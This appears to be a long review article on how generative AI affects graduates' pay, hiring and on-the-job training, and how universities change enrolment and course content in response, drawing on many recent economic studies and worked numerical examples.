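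The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 points for workers three years into their careers, did not clearly change for those 15 years in, and fell by 0.12 points for those 25 years in. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that some of what older workers know is tied to routines that AI has made less useful.

The return to schooling fell in the first year after the release, which is surprisingly early given how few firms were using AI. Changes in who gets hired could also explain part of the result. If employers in exposed occupations now hire only the most able beginners, early-career pay will change even if they value experience as much as before.

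Another 2026 working paper, by Absawy, uses the same survey and finds that the return to education has risen. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point to a change in how the Census Bureau records high pay. The bureau used to record any weekly earnings above $2,884.61 as that amount, but in April 2023 it began switching to a higher figure, the average for top earners. The rule affects 11.5% of records in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the least exposed. Researchers who don't adjust for the change will therefore see an apparent jump in educated workers' pay soon after ChatGPT's release.

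Other researchers have found a fall in the graduate pay premium, which that change cannot explain. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes their abstract, which puts the premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. If these are logarithms, as is usual, graduates' pay advantage fell from about 87% to 78%. In Goldin and Katz's framework of a race between education and technology, relative demand for graduates has had its first sustained drop in a series that starts in 1914. Pay growth slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, but the previous section's rival explanations apply here too.

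### Whether machines take the easy tasks or the hard ones

Pay can move in opposite directions in two equally exposed jobs. As Gans's example of the accounting clerk suggested, pay may rise and employment fall when machines take over a job's easy tasks, and the reverse may happen when they take over its hard ones. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) explain both effects with a model in which everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks, so automation changes how many people qualify.

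Computers seem to have had both effects between 1980 and 2018. The table shows US employment and average hourly pay after inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with complex reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory clerks once needed training to track stock and work out prices, but handheld scanners and inventory systems took over that work and left them mostly counting and shelving.

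Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its official description are, then compared task lists from 1977 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% and its employment tended to fall. They acknowledge that there may also be fewer accounting clerks because firms need only so much bookkeeping. The growth of online retail probably also helps explain why there are so many more inventory clerks.

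*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the model to AI. Writing routine code is one of a senior engineer's easier tasks, so AI that does it should make senior engineers more valuable. The same code is the hard part of a junior engineer's job, so the model predicts lower pay for junior engineers, but possibly more of them, as people with less technical training enter the field.

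So far, nearly the opposite has happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but little change in their base pay. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the gap has since narrowed. Pay may be slow to adjust.

AI may also be removing so many tasks that firms need fewer people, however easy the remaining work is. Autor and Thompson's own data show that occupations shrink when they lose tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study of job advertisements by Chen and co-authors, in which occupations prone to automation had both simpler skill requirements and falling demand.

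Diagnosis is one of a doctor's expert tasks, so AI that does it well could lower doctors' pay and, if licensing rules permit, let nurse practitioners take on better-paid work. A medical degree would then lose some of its value, and a nursing degree would gain some.

A student choosing an occupation would therefore do better to ask which of its tasks AI takes over than how many. The answer can change during a career. Software first took over the more skilled parts of Amazon's warehouse jobs, and robots are now starting to take over the simpler parts, which could make the remaining jobs scarcer and better paid. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new technology also creates new kinds of expertise that earn a premium. However, nobody can teach these before they exist.

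### Whether technical skills go out of date

A degree can also lose value because its content ages. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) describes pay over a career as depending on how fast workers learn on the job and how fast their skills become obsolete. In fast-changing fields, workers must keep learning new tasks from scratch, so each year of experience adds less to their pay. In survey data from 2009 to 2017, graduates in computer science, engineering and business had their largest pay advantage when they started work, and it shrank quickly with age.

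The survey interviewed each person only once, so it compared young graduates with a different group of older ones. Suppose technical graduates who started work in 1990 earned 20% more than other graduates throughout their careers, and those who started in 2015 earn 35% more throughout theirs. A survey in 2015 would show an advantage of 35% at age 23 and 20% at age 48. The advantage would seem to shrink with age, even though it had not shrunk for either group.

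*College Majors and Earnings Growth* (Choi, Kinsler and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, followed the same people over time by linking survey respondents to earnings records that go back as far as 1985. It found that the pay of engineering and computer science graduates grew at least as fast as that of graduates in fields such as humanities and education.

The two methods give different results in the paper's 2025 draft. Choi and colleagues first reproduced the original result, in which technical graduates' pay fell by about 15% relative to the comparison group between ages 23 and 50. When they added the same people's earnings from other years, about 18 years each on average, the fall shrank to about 3%, which could be due to chance. When they compared each person only with their own earlier earnings, technical graduates' pay grew slightly faster than the comparison group's.

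Business graduates still seemed to fall behind until the researchers accounted for how much of the year people worked. In their early twenties, they were more likely than other graduates to work most of the year, so the other graduates' annual earnings later caught up partly because those graduates began working more of the year.

More recent technical graduates did start with a larger advantage. One reason may be that they were stronger students. At the 100 most selective American institutions, the share of graduates in engineering and computer science rose from 12.6% in 1992 to 20.2% in 2019. Technical degrees also shifted towards computing.

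Following the same people over time is the better way to find out whether a graduate's advantage fades, so Deming and Noray's result about pay now looks doubtful. This does not affect their evidence that skill requirements change faster in technical jobs, which Choi and colleagues accept. Graduates may keep up with these changes by learning new skills. Deming and Noray also found that graduates leave fast-changing jobs, but the earnings records cannot be used to check this because they do not list occupations. The records also end in 2019, before LLMs.

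Revelio Labs' *What you study matters more than where you study* puts the first-year pay premium for computer science graduates at about $27,000, after more than a decade above $40,000. If new graduates keep this smaller premium throughout their careers, older computer science graduates will have a larger premium than younger ones. A survey that interviews each person only once will then make it look as if their skills gained value with age.

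### What job advertisements ask for

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) points out that job titles can stay the same while the work behind them changes. Wang and colleagues therefore studied the text of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One LLM listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another rated them much as in the beta exposure scores described earlier, giving each advertisement a score from 0 to 1.

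The average score rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. At the low point, employers asked for about 9% less of the work AI can speed up than at the peak. The most exposed occupations mainly involve writing, content creation, digital work and analysis.

The average score can fall because employers advertise a different mix of jobs or because they change what a job involves. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, scoring 0.6, and half are for nurses, scoring 0.2, so the average is 0.40. If analysts' share drops to 40% and nurses' rises to 60%, the average falls to 0.36. If the shares stay the same but employers remove enough report-writing from the analyst job to lower its score to 0.5, the average falls to 0.35.

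From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the decline since 2021, and changes within jobs for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together. For senior jobs, the mix accounted for 71%. Employers changed both the mix of junior jobs and the jobs themselves. Within highly exposed occupations, exposure fell most in advertisements for junior jobs. Beginners who do get such a job may therefore do different work from their predecessors.

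Wang and colleagues' average began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain the whole decline. Higher interest rates could have changed which jobs firms advertised, but it is less obvious why they would lead firms to change the tasks within a job. Advertisements also include only what employers choose to mention, so a task may disappear because AI now does it or because employers assume every applicant can do it with AI.

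Wang and colleagues did not analyse degree requirements, so their results do not show whether employers have become more or less likely to ask for a degree. A job with less report-writing and more client work might need one just as much as before.

Explicit demand for AI skills is concentrated in a few fields. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) finds that technical occupations dominate AI-related job advertisements in ten countries. Health and education together account for less than 5% of these advertisements, as do service jobs. However, many employers may expect staff to use AI without saying so.

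Employers are also advertising more for experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. People with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for the entry-level jobs. Earlier studies found junior and senior postings falling together, so this gap may be new. The figures do not separate occupations exposed to AI from others, so they are weak evidence about the gap's cause.

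### Judgement, checking AI's work and social skills

Students often hear that judgement, checking AI's output and social skills will keep their value. Much of this advice assumes that AI cannot acquire tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, such as how to recognise a friend in a baby photograph. That was broadly true of older software, because programmers had to spell out every step. Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI has largely overcome this limit because it learns from examples instead of explicit rules.

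A skill is therefore no longer safe from AI just because it is hard to write down. It is probably safer where AI has few examples to learn from, such as knowing how the departments of one hospital work together. Even these skills could become less safe as firms record more of their work. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that some economists already model AI as supplying knowledge of a particular context. If AI can do this, the value of experience would change.

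Some indirect evidence supports the case for judgement. The payroll study counts judgement as tacit knowledge, and experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on such knowledge. But the study's scores for tacit knowledge also cover coaching, repairing machines and growing food, so they don't show that judgement itself made the difference. It is also getting harder to defend the claim that AI lacks judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, and AI has improved since.

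Checking AI's work is a less secure skill than it sounds. The payroll study classifies auditing, quality control and compliance testing as codified knowledge, because people do them against written standards. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on this kind of knowledge. Noticing that a report answers the wrong question takes more than a written standard, so that skill may keep its value longer. But firms need people to check AI because it makes unpredictable mistakes, and they will need less checking as it becomes more reliable.

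In chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until computers became so strong that a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think something similar may be happening in customer service, where AI tools at first helped new staff learn the job faster.

Evidence from customer service also weakens the claim that social skills are safe. The payroll study counts knowledge of customers' needs as tacit, yet young people's employment in customer service has fallen. Dealing with people by text or telephone does not seem to protect a job. Therapists and social workers have low exposure scores, but those scores are based on the AI of early 2023. Social skills are more likely to keep their value where clients specifically want a human or the work requires someone to be physically present, since neither depends on AI being bad at conversation.

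This evidence covers at most the early years of a new graduate's career. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050, when today's students will be well into their careers.

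## How beginners gain experience when AI does junior work

Junior staff have long done simple work for less than it is worth in exchange for training. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The fees cover her salary while she learns to spot risky clauses. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, calls such jobs "secret apprenticeships". AI now does much of this simple work, and Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that these are precisely the tasks that used to train junior lawyers.

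### Why firms do not simply pay for training

Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere. Suppose training a beginner costs a firm $200,000 and raises the value of her later output by $500,000. Rivals can then bid for her, so her pay rises by nearly as much as her output and the firm recovers little. She would gain by paying for the training herself, but few beginners have the money, and a lender cannot repossess knowledge if she defaults. Simple junior work avoided this problem because the firm could recover the cost of training from the work she did while still learning.

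A firm that automates junior work also has no reason to consider what other firms lose. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing tasks and later become managers, and no single firm is big enough to change the number of experienced people. If learning on the job matters enough, the same technology can lead to two outcomes. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create new tasks, which beginners learn from. In the other, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate all the junior work and nobody learns. Profits are about the same in both, so workers bear nearly all the losses from the trap.

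Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones at the same rate. They warn that a tax on all AI could backfire by also discouraging new tasks.

### When training a beginner still pays

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models how a firm would train a beginner who cannot pay for training. The firm teaches her gradually, and she works for low wages until she knows everything. She can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the firm has to teach her enough each year to make staying worthwhile.

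In a simplified version, a fully trained adviser produces $100,000 a year, the interest rate is 10%, careers last indefinitely and trainees work unpaid. Knowledge that lets a trainee produce $40,000 a year is worth $400,000 to her. She gives up $40,000 by staying another year, so she will stay only if her knowledge is worth $440,000 at the end of it. Her output therefore has to grow by 10% a year. Because the firm also discounts future income at 10%, each year of her work is worth the same to it in today's money. Its total gain is her starting output multiplied by the number of years she takes to reach $100,000.

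The more the firm teaches the beginner at the start, the more she produces each year, but the sooner she finishes training and leaves. The firm gains most by starting her at about 37% (1/*e*) of full output. She then starts out producing about $37,000 a year and trains for ten years, and the firm gains $368,000.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) describes two effects of AI on this bargain. AI raises the minimum skill a beginner needs, because she is useful only if she can do better than AI alone. It may also make trained people more productive. The firm must now train her to that minimum first, so she may start closer to full output and finish her training sooner.

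| Output AI can match | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain before hiring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | – | 10.0 | $368,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.67 | 5.1 | $306,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | $179,000 |
| $80,000 | $250,000 | 3.13 | 10.0 | $920,000 |

The third column shows the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. Under Garicano and Rayo's condition, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if this ratio is above *e*, but it may or may not be if the ratio is lower. With a floor of $80,000 and a ceiling of $200,000, the ratio is only 2.5, but the firm still gains $733,000.

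Below the threshold, whether a firm hires a beginner depends largely on the cost of recruiting and supervising them. If that cost is $250,000, the firm in the second row would still hire, but the one in the third would not. Garicano (2025) warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that careers are most likely to collapse where these costs are high.

The table also assumes that the firm would get none of the trainee's output without her. If AI alone could produce the first $80,000 of that output each year, the firm's gain in the third row would shrink to about $19,000. A firm could check this by comparing what its trained staff produce using AI with what AI produces alone, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests. It would have to repeat the comparison as AI improves, because both amounts can change.

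### Learning from less skilled experts

Enrique Ide's model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* shows how AI could damage learning even if every beginner still has a job. Beginners in the model acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, and they become exactly as skilled as that expert. They compete for places with the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore don't receive the full value of the training they provide, so they automate too much of the work that beginners did for them. The displaced beginners go to less skilled experts, learn less, and later have less to pass on.

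In Ide's numerical illustration, an improvement in automation reduces the number of beginners each working expert employs from 1.7 to 1.2, and machines are twice as productive as beginners at the tasks they take over. Output immediately jumps to 68% above what it would have been without the improvement. But growth per generation (apparently about ten years) slows from about 30% to 10%. The lead shrinks to 41% after one generation and 19% after two, and is gone after three. After four, output is 16% lower than it would otherwise have been.

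These figures are not estimates. The result can reverse if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects, since they may then employ more beginners in total, even with fewer on each. Ide cites press reports that graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but says systematic evidence of this shift is scarce. The model also assumes that beginners can learn only from people, but AI might teach them too.

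### Whether AI helps beginners learn faster

The best-known workplace evidence comes from a study of 5,179 customer-support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised their productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% among the less experienced, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Agents who more often followed its suggestions learned faster, and the benefit continued when the tool was unavailable. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial.

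Experiments that test people without AI after they have used it have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In other trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but made them worse at working alone afterwards, mainly when they had asked it for solutions rather than hints.

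Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Some of their 211 participants studied with an AI assistant, and everyone was then tested without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and studying with AI raised them by roughly a quarter more than that. A smaller benefit remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, also found no sign that using AI harmed later unaided work, and people with less education did modestly better.

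How people use AI could explain much of this disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

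These experiments measure learning over hours or days, but becoming an expert takes years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records changed in ways the study associates with AI use generally improved more slowly, but those linked to elite competition teams did not. This is only a correlation, though it fits the idea that AI helps people who keep practising and harms those who use it instead of practising.

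Faster learning would not necessarily restore junior jobs. It could lower the cost of supervising beginners, which in Garicano and Rayo's model would help preserve those jobs. But firms in that model deliberately teach slowly, because a trainee who learns everything quickly can leave sooner. Young people's employment has also fallen in customer support, even though some of the best evidence that AI helps beginners comes from that occupation.

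### Whether universities can supply the practice

Employers seem less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work requires judgement. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. A randomly selected half of the firms read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and the other half read about entry-level tasks that require judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner averaged 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point less for the tasks that require judgement.

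About 31% of the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and 25% expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced staff. Most expected no change in either. Although these are stated intentions, they suggest that graduates who can start with complex work have better prospects. But people used to learn complex work by doing simple work first.

Garicano and Rayo both want universities to bring students above the floor before they start work. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that students need general principles from several disciplines so that they can direct AI and judge its output. Garicano's essay recommends teaching causal inference, how to diagnose faults in AI models, and knowledge of a particular industry. In the example above, the firm in the third row would hire again if better-prepared graduates cut its recruitment and supervision costs from $250,000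 to $150,000.

Courses alone may not give beginners the experience they need, so universities can also offer practice. Placements put students in a workplace for weeks or months, and cooperative degrees alternate terms of study with terms of paid work. In clinics, students serve real clients under a qualified supervisor.

Résumé experiments suggest that even a short placement helps applicants get interviews. *College major, internship experience, and employment opportunities* (Nunley, Pugh and colleagues, 2016) used fictitious applications to American business vacancies, with internships added to some at random. An internship raised the rate of interview requests by about 14%. *Student internships and employment opportunities after graduation* (Baert, Neyt and colleagues, 2021) found an increase of 12.6% across 1,248 applications in Belgium. If 20 in 100 applications normally lead to an interview,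 either increase would add fewer than three interviews.

In *Door Opener or Waste of Time?*, Saniter and Siedler (2014) compared German graduates who had faced different internship rules, because universities introduced or abolished compulsory internships at different times. Internships raised later wages by about 6%, mainly because former interns were more likely to work full-time and less likely to be unemployed in the first five years of their careers. This is better evidence than simply comparing interns with other students, since ambitious students are more likely to seek internships.

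All three studies predate ChatGPT, and none tests a full cooperative degree, which provides far more experience. The résumé experiments also show only that an internship gives an applicant an advantage over others, not that internships increase the total number of first jobs.

Placements also depend on the employers who are hiring fewer beginners. Interns usually do simple work, so a firm that uses AI for that work has less reason to take them. The Straits Times' *Apprenticeships, not internships, will boost fresh grad employment* (2026) argues for longer training because firms will still need experienced professionals in five or ten years. To fund such training, Garicano's essay points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share the cost. Kellogg Insight mentions shifting the cost to trainees, who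 would accept lower pay for a long period afterwards.

Clinics and supervised projects depend less on hiring, but they are expensive. If a supervisor costs $120,000 a year and can properly oversee eight students, supervision alone costs $15,000 a year for each full-time place. Simulated work is cheaper, and AI can play the client or produce a flawed report for students to correct. Simulation probably suits skills with a clear standard, such as finding errors in accounts. It is less likely to teach students how a particular client behaves or what colleagues leave unsaid, and employers may not count it as experience.

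### Signs that a shortage of experts is forming

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that the next generation of senior experts will not arrive on schedule. This is hard to check because a fall in recruitment takes years to affect the number of experienced workers. If recruitment fell in 2023, the number of people with five years' experience would only begin to fall in 2028.

Evidence from robots suggests what to look for as AI takes over junior work. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) found that in American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, workers' average age rose more and pay increased more steeply with age. In their model, automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, so fewer young people choose careers that take years to pay off. This can reduce long-run output even when labour and credit markets work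 perfectly, but only if the automation saves firms little money.

None of these signs is enough on its own to show a shortage of experienced workers. The average age rises whenever firms hire fewer beginners, even if they have all the experts they need. Senior pay may rise because AI makes experienced people more productive. The evidence for a shortage would be stronger if pay rose fastest for people with about five to ten years' experience while their numbers fell, and if vacancies at that level stayed open for longer. Firms might also start hiring and training beginners again because they could no longer recruit experienced staff from rivals.

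Researchers testing Ide's version would need to follow beginners from employer to employer, because the damage would not show up in the number of junior jobs. They would check whether graduates move to less productive firms after the best firms automate, and whether those graduates' pay and output then grow more slowly. If AI learns to do senior work before the smaller cohorts reach that level, firms may never notice that they have too few experts.

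## How quickly universities change what they teach

When employers want more graduates in a subject, American universities usually produce them within a few years, but individual courses tend to change little until someone new teaches them. How fast a university can respond to AI therefore depends on whether students need to choose other subjects, the university needs to offer more places, or teachers need to rewrite their courses.

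### How degrees follow job openings

In *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023) tested whether four-year universities respond to employer demand. They took about 153 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2017 and kept those that asked for a bachelor's degree. When an advertisement named no major, a machine-learning model estimated which of 66 majors would suit it. They used LinkedIn profiles to find where each university's graduates tend to live, and measured demand in those places.

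Simply comparing job advertisements with degrees could mislead, because firms sometimes open offices where universities already train the people they need. Conzelmann and colleagues therefore predicted local demand from the national growth of each industry and the industries each area already had. For example, when the technology industry grows nationally, demand for computer science graduates rises most at universities whose graduates move to technology hubs.

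The estimated elasticity of degrees awarded with respect to job advertisements is about 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.76). If advertisements for a university's graduates in a major grow by an extra 10% over five years, the number of degrees it awards in that major grows by about an extra 13% over seven years. A programme that would have awarded 200 degrees a year would instead award about 226. The response is generally smaller when measured over a shorter period.

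This estimate is a weaker guide to what AI might do because it compares the same major at different universities. That comparison removes any change in demand that affects the major nationwide, and AI could affect a major almost everywhere at once. Across majors nationally, degrees and job advertisements tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.40. Demand for teachers rose sharply while education degrees fell, and computer science degrees grew quickly although advertisements for those graduates grew more slowly than average. Conzelmann and colleagues distrust the national comparison because some industries moved their advertising online earlier than others. Their study shows that universities can respond to employers, but not how much degrees across the country would change in response to a national shift in demand.

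### Who teaches the extra students

More students can take a subject only if the university has room for them. At 114 institutions with detailed records, departments seem to have made room by using more teachers outside the tenure track (the route to a permanent academic post). These teachers also taught more credits, though both estimates are imprecise. The number of advanced classes hardly changed, so those classes probably got bigger.

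Cost limits this growth. Elasticities were 1.4 in the cheapest third of majors and 2.3 in the middle third, but close to zero in the most expensive third. Communications, social sciences and health responded most, with elasticities above 2. The Upjohn Institute's *Colleges respond to employers’ needs, new research finds* lists the humanities, physical sciences and education as the least responsive. Highly selective and research-intensive universities barely responded.

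Nursing is an important exception to the figure for health. It is among the most expensive majors to teach, and Conzelmann and colleagues think that cheaper ones, such as nutrition, drove the response. A student who gives up computer science for nursing may therefore not find a place. Increasing nursing enrollment requires both places and students who want them, so lower tuition fees would not help much if the university could not teach more nursing students.

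### Students are leaving computer science

*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year. Enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Goldman scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI will automate the jobs their recent graduates hold, and found that students were moving towards safer majors, a pattern that did not exist before 2024–25.

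*How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, seems to contradict this. It reports that enrolment in the fifth of degree subjects most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017.

Much of the disagreement between EIG and Goldman comes from how they define exposure. EIG uses the GPT-4-rated beta scores, which count any large time saving and rank engineering and business as highly exposed. Goldman uses automation risk and treats engineering as fairly safe. Growth in engineering therefore counts as a move towards AI exposure in EIG's analysis and away from it in Goldman's. EIG's comparison with 2017 also includes several years before ChatGPT existed.

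When EIG compared 2025 only with 2024, subjects more exposed to AI tended to grow more slowly, but the relationship just missed statistical significance. Both analyses found a clear fall in computer science, but there is little sign that students are generally leaving subjects whose graduates do work AI can speed up.

The latest figures show a steeper fall. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions was 12.4% lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, while enrolment in health subjects was 6.2% higher. The fall in computing had been 3.6% in autumn 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and 8.4% the following spring. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly this autumn, so a general fall in student numbers does not explain the decline in computing. The autumn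 2026 figures are provisional, as only about 46% of institutions had reported, and final numbers are due in January (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026).

Total enrolment also changes more slowly than the choices of new students. Suppose a computer science department has 100 students in each of its four years. If the final-year students graduate and nobody else changes subject, total enrolment falls by 12.4% only if the new intake is about 50 students. The actual fall in new students is probably smaller, because some older students also switch to other subjects.

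Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) describes a poll in which 16% of students, and 25% of those in technology subjects, said they had changed their major because of AI. EIG points out that the pollsters did not ask whether these students had moved towards AI-exposed work or away from it. Some may have been reacting to the weak job market for programmers, which AI may not have caused.

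### How close courses are to recent research

A university can double its computer science intake without changing what it teaches. To measure course content, *The Education-Innovation Gap* (Biasi and Ma, 2022) compares the wording of 1.7 million American university syllabi from 1998 to 2018 with that of 20 million academic articles.

For each syllabus, they calculated its average similarity to older articles, typically about 16 years old, and to recent ones, typically about two years old. The gap is

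100 × (similarity to older articles) / (similarity to recent articles)

A smaller gap means a more up-to-date course. If a syllabus has a similarity of 0.047 to older articles and 0.050 to recent ones, its gap is 94, which is about average. A computing course that taught Visual Basic in 2020 would have a larger gap than one that taught Julia, a newer programming language. Terms that are common everywhere get little weight, so covering a classic method raises a statistics course's gap only a little.

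Courses differ greatly in how up to date they are. To move a course from the most dated quarter to the most up-to-date quarter, a teacher would have to replace at least about 70% of a typical syllabus.

When a new teacher takes over a course, the gap immediately falls by as much as it would if about 10% of a typical syllabus were replaced. If a course changed hands every five years and nobody revised it in between, its new teachers would replace only about a fifth of its content in a decade.

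Biasi and Ma conclude that people who teach the same course for years tend to leave it unchanged, but their evidence is indirect. They found that courses about to get a new teacher followed the same trend as other courses, which would also happen if all teachers updated their courses at the same modest rate.

Assistant professors, who are usually early in their careers and on the tenure track, teach the newest material. Their courses are more current than those of teachers off the tenure track by the equivalent of about 19% of a syllabus. Full professors' courses are about as dated as those of teachers off the tenure track. Teachers who publish more also teach newer material, especially in graduate courses.

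Hiring temporary teachers lets a department take more students quickly, and any new teacher is likely to update a course somewhat. But a department that wanted the newest content would do better to hire assistant professors, which takes longer and commits the university to higher costs for years.

A course's closeness to research also differs from its usefulness at work. A philosophy seminar can follow the latest journals without teaching anything an employer wants, and an accounting course can teach current tax software that no academic has written about. The measure is still relevant to jobs, since *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* finds that newer content raises graduates' earnings.

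### What has changed in courses since ChatGPT

Teachers have mostly changed how they test students and which uses of AI they allow. *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (Grove, 2026) reports on an analysis of 31,692 syllabi from a Texas university between 2021 and 2025. Many teachers introduced strict AI rules after ChatGPT's release, then relaxed them in every discipline except the arts and humanities. A teacher can rewrite such a rule in an afternoon without changing what the course teaches.

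*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 36,357 syllabi from the University of Michigan to calculate how much of each course's final grade came from work that students could hand to AI, such as take-home essays and problem sets. This share peaked during the pandemic and has fallen since, though it remains above its pre-pandemic level. The fall began before ChatGPT was released, so much of it may be a return to classroom exams.

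The Michigan study also provides evidence on whether a degree can still signal ability. If students were getting better marks by having AI do their work, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on take-home work. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no robust sign of this and could rule out an average rise above 0.11 points on the four-point scale. Grades in those courses also correlated with students' earlier test scores about as closely as before. Studies from Israel and Texas found that grades rose more in such courses, but the effects were small and mostly not statistically distinguishable from Michigan's.

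*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) reports a small survey in which 13 of 15 teachers had changed a course because of AI, most commonly altering 20–40% of assignments. Average grades rose by 0.25 points in the courses of the two teachers who had changed nothing and by 0.01 in the others. With only two teachers in the first group, that difference could easily have a cause other than the course changes.

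Changes to subject matter are harder to find outside technical fields. The best evidence comes from Portugal, where official records list the courses in every accredited degree. For a master's thesis, *AI Integration in Portuguese Higher Education*, Ferreira (2026) searched the study plans of more than 3,000 programmes from 2011 to 2025 for courses explicitly about AI. Programmes re-accredited after ChatGPT's release were 2.7 percentage points more likely to include one than those re-accredited earlier. That is a sizeable relative increase, because fewer than 6% of the records in the data included such a course.

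The increase was more than 11 points in engineering, but there was no significant change in the arts, humanities or health. Universities had also created 19 programmes with "Artificial Intelligence" in the title, all since 2020. Some of this growth would probably have happened without ChatGPT, since AI was already a fashionable engineering subject.

Ferreira's method also misses some changes. A search for AI courses cannot detect that a law lecturer now spends three weeks on checking AI-drafted contracts, because the course title stays the same. Nor can it detect that a programme has moved time from routine analysis to negotiation. The thesis therefore measures the spread of teaching about AI, which is only part of what supporters of teaching AI in every discipline want. It provides almost no evidence on whether universities are shifting their teaching towards work AI does badly.

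Computing teachers have more reason than most to rethink their courses, because they can see how AI affects the work they are training people for. In an earlier survey cited by *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), they broadly agreed that they should update their traditional learning objectives because of generative AI, though teachers can easily agree with this without changing their courses.

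### How a university approves a course or degree

University teachers can usually change their readings, lectures and assignments without approval. A new course normally needs approval from the department and a curriculum committee, which often takes a few months to a year. Changing which courses are required takes longer, partly because other departments may depend on those requirements. If computer science drops a mathematics requirement, for example, the mathematics department may lose students and funding.

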